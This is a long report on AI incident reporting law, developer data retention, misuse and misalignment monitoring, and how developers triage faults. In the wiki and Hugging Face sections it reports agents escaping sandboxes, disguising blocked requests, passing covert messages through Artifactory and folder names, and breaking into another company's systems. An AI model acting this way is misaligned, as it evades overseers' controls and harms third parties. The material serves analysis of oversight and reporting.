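Anthropic might hear about the incident indirectly. National authorities must notify the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. But the articles don't require the Commission to tell Anthropic, and a summary that has gone through two government bodies may not include the prompt or the model's version.

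The notice does reach the developer when one company makes both the model and the system, for example if OpenAI sold its own hiring tool. This summer's amendments require providers of most such high-risk systems to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, but this requirement, like the rest of Article 73, may not bind them yet.

### Which EU duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed Article 26 and most of the rules on which systems count as high-risk. These now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The regulation didn't postpone the duties to monitor and report in Articles 72 and 73, which belong to a different chapter.

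Two sources differ on when these duties start. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats them as having applied since August 2, 2026 for systems in many regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, tells companies that the duty to report incidents starts on the later dates.

The central bank's reading seems closer to how the law will work in practice. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules take effect falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. A system that never changes significantly might never have to comply, unless it is meant for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030. A product built on a rented model such as Claude could lose its exemption if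 switching to a new version of the model counts as a significant change.

### The EU code for model developers

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how they can meet it. Signing the code is optional, and developers can show that they comply in other ways. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

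Developers that sign the code promise to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also promise to make it easier for deployers, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". This wording doesn't clearly require a developer without such a channel to create one.

A report to the AI Office should describe the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, including the inputs that led to the model's output. If the airline used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic wouldn't have those inputs. The code requires developers to report only "to the best of their knowledge", so Anthropic could leave the inputs out.

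The deadlines depend on severity and start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The shortest deadline, two days, is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

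These deadlines start only when the developer knows about the harm, so they don't help if it happens inside a deployer's product and the deployer doesn't report it. For now, a report that Anthropic must make to the AI Office may depend on the airline choosing to tell Anthropic what happened.

The code also requires a developer to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and to update it if events undermine the case that those risks are acceptable. It lists serious incidents and near misses among its examples of such events.

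### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

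- unauthorized access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or theft or alteration of them, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for instance through an unsupervised cyberattack
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
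- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The fourth kind of incident doesn't require any harm, so it is the closest SB 53 comes to making misalignment itself reportable. But the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. If a very capable model were trained with less computing power, the law would only encourage its developer to report incidents, not require it.

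SB 53 doesn't require deployers to report, but California's Office of Emergency Services must give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents, and deployers can use it. The office asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the event involved a model's internal use. It must review developers' reports but "may" choose whether to review the public's. These provisions don't require it to forward a deployer's report to the developer.

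Other deployers won't learn much from these reports either. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office publishes only an anonymized yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law does require developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a frontier model, so the airline's engineer might spend less time looking for one.

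New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March 2026, will take effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law in many respects, and IRMI describes a reporting route for the public that covers the same four items. The main difference is speed. A large developer will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that takes longer to make that determination therefore has longer to report. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

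### The wiki incident

In the early summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI took over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents had been given timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to share answers and methods for escaping their sandbox, including a way to disguise blocked requests as permitted traffic. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, and the agents put up backup pages.

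The agents made their first post on May 24. Visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The public found out only in September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction from DSEwiki's edit history. They counted roughly 17,000 posts there and 18,000 across all the sites involved.

OpenAI said it had treated the episode as a research matter of the kind it describes in system cards. But it handled its models' July breach of Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it the next day.

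It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident to anyone. Articles 26 and 73 of the AI Act wouldn't have applied even if they had been in force, because the agents weren't working as a high-risk product. OpenAI has signed the EU code, but The Next Web concludes that the incident didn't clearly fit the code's categories. Anyone could apparently edit the wiki, so posting there probably wasn't a serious cybersecurity breach, and filling a dormant site with junk isn't serious harm to property. The sandbox tricks are harder to rule out as a serious breach, since they were aimed at OpenAI's own controls. The episode might also count as a near miss, but OpenAI would then have to update its risk report only if the episode undermined the case that the model's risks were acceptable.

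Under California's law, the first three kinds of incident don't apply because nobody died or got hurt. The fourth is a closer match, since disguising blocked requests looks like deception to get around controls, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI designed the tasks to elicit it. But the behavior must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that thousands of agents sharing escape methods did show this, but the developer makes the first judgment, and OpenAI could defend concluding that they didn't. New York's law wasn't in force at the time.

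The moderator could have filed a report through California's public channel, but the state asks people who do so to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The moderator had only a flood of strange posts, mostly from Microsoft cloud addresses, as evidence.

OpenAI has since promised its own framework for disclosing misalignment, and wants some reporting to be compulsory. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says the company supports requiring developers to notify an affected organization promptly when a model gets around security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. That rule probably wouldn't entitle the owner of an open wiki to a notice either.

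### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) examine nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. They identify seven features that distinguish these systems, including who reports, how far a risk must materialize before it is reported, whether reporting is mandatory and whether reporters can stay anonymous. They discuss roles for both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. US aviation has both kinds of reporting: an airline must notify federal investigators of a crash, while its pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

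Compulsion can produce reports that a company would otherwise have no reason to send. If *F* is the fine for keeping quiet and *d* is the chance of having to pay it, the deployer gains by reporting if

*qB* + *dF* > *C*.

In the earlier example, a report cost the airline $1,000. A 2% chance of a $100,000 fine for not reporting would have an expected cost of $2,000, so the airline would report even if a fix was worth nothing to it. California's legislators made a similar case for requiring developers to report, finding that some did not voluntarily provide consistent and sufficient information.

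The fine works only if someone might discover the incident. Outsiders uncovered the wiki incident because the agents had posted on a public site that kept its edit history. When the evidence is in an airline's private logs, *d* may be close to zero. The company also initially decides whether an event is serious enough to report, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* warned in 2024 that the "serious incident" threshold would be hard to apply uniformly.

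A fine also gives the company no reason to write a better report than the law requires. In California, a few sentences could be enough, and the state doesn't have to ask for the prompt, the model's version or how often the error occurs.

Lawyers may cut the report down further. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* warns that regulators often act on reports, possibly within seven days. The Commission has said that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. A lawyer might well delete a sentence like "we think the model ignores the second instruction" from a letter to a regulator, though an engineer can write it in a voluntary bug report.

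Lowering the thresholds would bring in events like the wiki incident, along with many trivial ones that officials would have to read. A confidential, voluntary channel suits near misses better, particularly if the body that runs it can't punish anyone. The EU's rule for deployers discourages candor, since an airline that reports a risk in its applicant-ranking system will also have to stop using the system. If the airline is halfway through hiring 2,000 cabin crew, its managers will have a strong incentive to decide that what they saw wasn't a risk.

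## What developers learn from usage logs without a report

Even if the airline tells nobody about its chat agent's mistakes, a record of them may exist outside the company because every conversation passes through the computers that run the model. If the airline buys Claude directly from Anthropic, Anthropic may temporarily have a copy of the chat in which the agent gave a passenger the wrong fare deadline. Whether Anthropic's staff may read it depends on the airline's contract, the version of Claude, and which company sold the access.

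### What developers may keep

By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to enforce its usage policies and prevent harm. The logs may contain prompts and replies. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer opts in.

Anthropic has a similar rule on training but describes its storage in two ways. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to *API and data retention*, it doesn't retain conversations by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true, since immediate deletion is also deletion within 30 days, but an engineer can't tell from them whether Anthropic will still have a conversation from a few days ago.

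If Anthropic's automatic filters flag a conversation as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. The filters are meant to detect misuse by customers. A model that misstates a fare deadline doesn't break the policy, so Anthropic will probably delete that conversation unread.

Google stores more, but mostly for the customer's benefit. Its *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that are on by default for many newer projects and are kept for up to 55 days. They are private to the customer's project, and Google doesn't use them to improve its products unless the customer shares them. Google keeps separate records for abuse monitoring. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, its employees may read flagged text in those records, but only to enforce its policies.

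Developers can study their own consumer chat products far more closely than an airline's chatbot, because they have much more freedom to use the conversations. People on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether Anthropic may train on their conversations, and if they agree, Anthropic keeps new ones for five years instead of 30 days. Google uses conversations in the Gemini app to improve its models, and human reviewers read some of the conversations (Google, 2026).

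### Sharing by choice

A deployer can choose to share its data with the developer. Google gives customers who join its Contributor Tier up to 50% off some models, and in return it may use their traffic to improve its products and train its models. Customers can also pick particular logs, add ratings and comments, and share only those.

That second option would suit an airline with a dozen wrong answers to show, but Google asks customers not to include personal or confidential information, which rules out passengers' bookings. Google also disconnects the data from the customer's account before reviewers see it, as Anthropic does with its feedback.

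Anthropic's Development Partner Program covers only Claude Code sessions that go through Anthropic's own API. Anthropic stores these sessions for up to two years. The airline's programmers could share their coding sessions this way, but not the chat agent's conversations with passengers.

### Zero data retention

Banks and hospitals often don't want the developer to keep anything, so some ask for zero data retention. OpenAI's version makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. Anthropic's version has a wider exception that may let it keep conversations its safety systems have flagged. Anthropic also keeps the filters' results, so it can know that a filter was triggered without knowing what the customer wrote.

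In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its strongest models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days. Its staff can't normally read this traffic, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations. Each time they do, the access goes into a log that they can't alter.

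Many regulated companies found this hard to accept, and both developers have since proposed a compromise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across related requests, while the text stays in storage the customer controls or is encrypted with keys only the customer has. OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem but doesn't see the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which flags go straight to the customer, whose own staff investigate. While Anthropic phases in this system, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention.

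These systems are mainly meant to catch misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen passwords, although OpenAI also mentions agents that keep working after someone tells them to stop. If a bank's agent did that, OpenAI might receive a signal that something serious had happened. OpenAI's researchers would still need the bank to send them the conversation to find out why the agent ignored the order.

### Buying through a cloud platform

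Amazon Bedrock doesn't pass customers' conversations to Anthropic now, but for a time it was set to for Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to agree to let Anthropic keep their prompts and replies for 30 days, with human review. With every earlier model, this data had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since taken over the review.

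Bedrock's rules for most OpenAI models are less strict. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock keeps only traffic that a filter has flagged, stores it for up to 30 days for automated checks, and doesn't share it with OpenAI.

An airline can also buy Claude from AWS through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data under the same terms as on its own API. So two airlines could both say that they use "Claude on AWS", but Anthropic might hold only one airline's conversations. Google Cloud similarly offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages.

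| How the deployer gets the model | Conversations the developer may hold | What the developer may use them for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Enforcing its policies and preventing harm |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Up to 30 days, or two years if flagged | Enforcing its policies, plus anonymized research if the contract allows it |
| Anthropic's API, Fable models | 30 days, or longer if flagged | Safety checks, with human review of flagged text |
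| Google's paid API | Abuse-monitoring records | Enforcing its policies |
| Google's Contributor Tier | Traffic to the discounted models | Improving products and training models |
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's API with zero data retention | None, apart from the exceptions above | Legal duties and, at Anthropic, enforcing its policies |
| Amazon Bedrock | None, because AWS holds any retained text | Nothing |

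### Searching for unhappy users

Even when a developer is allowed to study conversations, there are far too many for people to read. Sheahan, whose ChatGPT cases illustrated the difference between misalignment and lack of ability, describes how OpenAI uses models to search conversations.

A reasoning model scans past conversations and flags those in which the user's mood gets worse, even if the user doesn't complain openly and only the tone changes. It checks whether ChatGPT might have caused this, describes what went wrong, and quotes the evidence. Models then group and summarize the diagnoses so that staff can see which problems keep coming up.

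Developers can find a failure in usage logs without naming it in advance. In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its center was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, described a different earthquake, and kept insisting there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it. Each of those replies would look harmless on its own.

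Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mood is therefore a useful clue, but most violations could still occur in conversations where it doesn't worsen. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, the 5,000 that worsened would contain 100 violations and the other 95,000 would contain 950. Searching only the conversations that worsened would miss about 90% of the violations.

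One of Sheahan's examples shows how much detection can depend on luck. A user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation because the message described the user's distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search might have missed a scammer who asked for a cheerful message.

OpenAI also compared three models as judges. It built a test from real ChatGPT conversations and people's attempts to provoke bad behavior, and had human experts label the problems. The judges rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5 came closest to the experts' ratings, followed by o3 and then o1, an older model. GPT-5 was also best at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms, mainly because it missed fewer real problems. Letting the judges think for longer also improved their severity ratings, but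 by less than changing the model did.

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so current models would probably do even better. But OpenAI deliberately put more misbehavior into the test than real traffic contains, so a larger share of a judge's flags would be false alarms in practice. A separate check was encouraging: the judges used only the text of conversations to find differences between models that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o.

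The method has two limits for the airline. First, OpenAI applied it to conversations from ChatGPT users whose settings allowed this, not to other companies' products. Second, it can detect a failure only if the user's reaction shows some sign of it. The passenger who hears the wrong deadline thanks the agent and leaves, and an automated pipeline that sorts insurance claims has no user to react. A judge could still catch the wrong deadline by comparing the answer with the fare rules in the prompt, but only if the developer had the airline's conversation and permission to study it.

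### Alerts from the developer to the deployer

OpenAI also monitors other companies' agents for misalignment while they work and tells the deployer when it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automatic system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the stakes are high, such as when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system checks whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly. The review happens in the background, so the agent may already have deleted something by the time the system raises a concern.

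A deployer's protection depends on how its software calls the model. The system monitors all Responses API requests to the models it covers. It can stop a conversation only if the deployer uses one of three mechanisms that let OpenAI recognize later requests as part of the same conversation. Otherwise, it can send an alert, but the agent continues. The system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, so a deployer that stayed with that API to avoid a change in its model's behavior doesn't get these alerts.

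To receive alerts, the deployer has to set up an address for them. The first message contains little more than an ID, which the deployer's software uses to fetch the alert itself. The alert gives:

- the category of concern
- the IDs of the request and the reply
- whether OpenAI registered a block on further requests
- sometimes, a reason

The reason describes only the category, not what the agent did. It can also be empty, including for customers with zero data retention, presumably because OpenAI has promised not to keep the text needed for an explanation.

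The deployer has to supply the rest by matching the IDs to its own logs, finding out which tools the agent used and what they changed, and asking the person responsible what the agent was supposed to do. A deployer that keeps no logs can do very little with an alert.

Suppose an airline's agent, built on an OpenAI model, cancels 180 bookings in a minute and OpenAI's system raises an alert. The airline may know at once that a storm grounded the flight and a manager ordered the cancellations, or it may find that nobody asked for them. OpenAI can't easily tell these cases apart, and warns that its system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. An explanation from the airline would help OpenAI find out how often its alerts are right.

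But OpenAI's guide doesn't describe any way for deployers to report whether an alert was correct. OpenAI only asks them to save their records and review the agent's work. The closest thing is in its announcement of Private Safety Processing, where OpenAI says customers can share information to appeal a decision, clarify legitimate activity or support an investigation into abuse. An airline has a good reason to appeal if OpenAI wrongly stopped its agent, but little reason to write in after a correct alert, because it already has what it needed. If OpenAI judged its system by the replies it received, it would probably think the system was worse than it is.

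### Studying conversations that nobody reads

In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying conversations without letting its researchers read them. People use models in so many ways that their use is very hard to monitor, and Anthropic also wanted to protect users' privacy. Clio helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. Anthropic also used it to find where its safety filters were reacting too often or too rarely. Filters that react too often cause some of the unwanted refusals that deployers complain about.

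The tool, now called Anthropic Insights, lets researchers ask a question about a set of conversations, such as what kind of advice people want. Claude answers the question for each conversation. The software then groups the answers, and the researchers see only the groups and each group's share of the conversations.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams use the method. They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from Claude's chat product or Claude Code. The pilot showed that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that the mistake is hard to notice because nobody can read the conversations.

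Anthropic's researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review for every new set of results. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually and creatively than Claude's users do, so some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

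The teams' findings also suggest that users' unhappiness is an unreliable sign of failure. In the Oxford team's early results, people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them, and Claude is sometimes right to disagree. The Stanford team found that friction was common but often useful, because it made people clarify what they wanted. A judge that blamed Claude for every exchange with an unhappy user would therefore count some of its better answers as failures.

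None of the three studies included conversations from deployers' own products. Anthropic's separate study of API traffic couldn't have picked up a fault that affected only one airline, but a study like it might reveal one that affected many. If the share of conversations in which a customer corrects the agent rose from 2% to 4% in the week after a new model came out, Anthropic's researchers would know that something had probably changed. But they would see only the percentages, so they would still need an airline to send them an example to find out what the agent was getting wrong.

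## What a developer does with a report

Suppose the airline's engineer has sent Anthropic a careful report about the wrong fare deadline. Someone at Anthropic has to decide whether it repeats an earlier report, what kind of fault it describes and how serious it is. Engineers then try to reproduce the behavior, find its cause and choose a fix, and ideally someone tells the airline the result. A true report can fail at any of these steps. Developers publish almost nothing about how they handle ordinary tickets, so most of the evidence comes from their own accounts of faults that many people had noticed. These accounts probably make the process look better than it is, because developers did eventually act on the reports behind them.

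### Sorting the complaints

Merging duplicate reports saves time and shows how many customers have the same problem. But customers describe symptoms, and symptoms are an unreliable way to tell which reports are duplicates.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

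- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium.
- On March 26, it released a change that would delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion happened again on every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more.

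Each change affected different users at different times, so the changes looked like one vague decline. If Anthropic had merged the complaints into a single ticket and fixed the first cause, the ticket would have seemed wrong or unsolvable when people kept complaining.

The deletion bug could have led to the opposite mistake. Anthropic believes the bug also made users' allowances run out faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored work from earlier requests. Some users therefore reported a forgetful model, and others reported a problem with their usage limits. A support team could easily send the first set of reports to the model's researchers and the second to billing, and neither would know that the other had reports of the same bug.

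Small faults are also hard to see among ordinary complaints. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of its answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline looked like normal variation at first. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's postmortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one bug affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on August 5, and 16% at its worst on August 31.

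A rough calculation shows why the early reports were easy to miss. Suppose a user who gets a faulty answer is ten times as likely to complain as anyone else. If the fault affects a share *f* of requests, total complaints rise by a factor of

1 + 9*f*.

When a fault affects 0.8% of requests, complaints rise by about 7%, which could be normal daily variation. When it affects 16%, they more than double. Anthropic therefore had much less reason to believe the people who complained in the first week of August than those who complained at the end of the month, though both groups were equally right.

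The airline's report has a different problem. If a support worker calls the wrong deadline a "hallucination", it gets grouped with the many invented facts that everyone already knows about. The label hides that the model had the correct fare rules and misread them, which is a more specific and perhaps more fixable fault.

### Trying to reproduce the fault

Anthropic's tests didn't catch the bugs of 2025. In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company as saying this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the finished work can give full marks to a session in which the model made a mistake and then corrected it, even though a user who saw the mistake would still be annoyed.

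Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at customers' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to find the bugs. An airline has good reason to want such limits, but if it complains that Claude has got worse and attaches no conversation, the engineers may not be allowed to read the exchanges that would show the fault.

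Engineers also have to test on the setup where the problem occurred. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and at least one of the 2025 bugs was specific to Google's TPU chips. An engineer who tried to reproduce that bug on other chips would not have seen it.

In 2026, Anthropic had trouble reproducing the faults even in its own product. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. An internal experiment made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public builds. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

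Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code it needed, but Opus 4.6 didn't. Models that can find such bugs should reduce the work at this stage, but someone still has to decide first that the complaint deserves a search.

Anthropic thanked users who had sent reports with the `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples online, because they "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems". This is good evidence that detailed reports matter, since a company has little reason to exaggerate how much it depended on outsiders to find its own bugs.

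An airline that complained about Claude in March might have been describing a different problem. The three changes affected Claude Code, an office product called Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. Anthropic's explanation might have applied if the airline's engineers had built their refund agent with the SDK. If they called the API directly, the fault had another cause, which they still had to find. A report that said only "Claude has been worse since March" would not have shown which case applied.

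### Service faults and learned behavior

All six of these faults were in the hardware, software, settings and prompts that Anthropic uses to run the model. They produced worse answers instead of error codes, so customers could easily mistake them for a change in the model itself. Learned behavior comes from training, so restarting a server or correcting a line of code won't remove it.

The same batch of complaints can include both software bugs and problems with the model's behavior. Among the Codex complaints of 2025, a software bug caused the switching between languages, while engineers looking into reports of slowness found that the model tended to retry tasks.

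OpenAI's best account of tracing a learned behavior is *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. They found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen 175% after GPT-5.1's launch.

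Users' complaints had started the investigation, but it covered mentions of goblins only because an employee had a hunch about them. Even then, the numbers didn't look alarming, and OpenAI set the matter aside for a few months. Judged by harm, that was reasonable, since an occasional mention of a goblin is harmless.

Mentions of goblins increased after GPT-5.4 came out, and OpenAI looked again. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI could see this pattern because it could compare traffic across personalities, which a customer with one odd reply could not do.

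The researchers then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. This explained the goblins in Nerdy replies, but goblins were also spreading in replies without that personality. OpenAI tracked the mentions in both kinds of reply during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion.

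OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop in training. Training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded replies mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention them more often. Some of its replies then became examples for later training, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the examples used to train GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found frogs, but most of those mentions were legitimate.

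### Choosing a fix

The quickest remedy is usually to restore what worked before, as OpenAI did when it replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one. Anthropic likewise withdrew its instruction about shorter replies four days after release. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but after the complaints Anthropic ran a wider set of tests while removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%.

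Retraining takes much longer. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so that model also overused goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress mentions of them. An airline that called GPT-5.5 from its own software wouldn't have that instruction and would have to write its own if its refund agent started mentioning gremlins.

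| What people noticed | Cause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Bug in the systems that run Claude | August 5 to September 4, 2025 |
| Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 |
| Claude Code forgot its reasons | Bug that kept deleting its reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 |
| Claude Code wrote worse code | Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to 20, 2026 |
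| Goblins | Reward used in training | At least November 2025 to April 2026 |

A change that solves a problem for some customers can create one for others. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Other users then complained that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints it restored the higher setting. Both groups had reported accurately what they saw, but if Anthropic had heard only from the users who complained about delays, it might have counted the change as a success.

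### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A developer can misjudge the severity of a warning even when it comes from inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI describes a series of earlier warning signs.

On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's research systems, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and began using Artifactory as a message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

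On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders linked the scanning to a hacking evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Correctly linking the activity to the evaluation seems to have made it look less serious than it was, since an evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking.

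Artifactory then crashed on July 4 under the agents' traffic. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and over two days OpenAI blocked the flaw and removed the password-like credential the agents had been sharing. OpenAI also reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

On July 8, agents found a new way to leave messages, by writing them in folder names. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. OpenAI had repaired a security hole, but the models may well have learned to look for similar ones. The leaders of incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and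 OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reports a stronger admission from OpenAI, that some early signs should have triggered one.

Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent German researcher, also found traces of the agents' May activity while studying logs. Two compromised Hugging Face accounts had been sending the site files in unusual formats, with activity dating from May 13. He and other researchers thought the agents were mapping the site's systems to find a way in. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, which had led the reconstruction of the wiki incident, called the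 activity a clear warning sign that could have prevented the July attack.

OpenAI describes the events of May 13 more mildly. It says an agent was looking for a protein database file and tried to find it using a Hugging Face user's access token (a kind of password) that was already exposed on the internet. OpenAI also says agents used six more exposed tokens on May 26, but it found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. OpenAI's account and Von Arx's needn't conflict, since an agent looking for a file may also test a site's defenses. But a triage team would probably rate the case as less severe if it relied on OpenAI's description than if it relied on Von Arx's.

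It is unclear whether Wiedermann-Moeller told OpenAI about the findings before they became public. Reuters published them on September 16, two months after the attack, in a story that CNA carried as *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

### What the reporter hears

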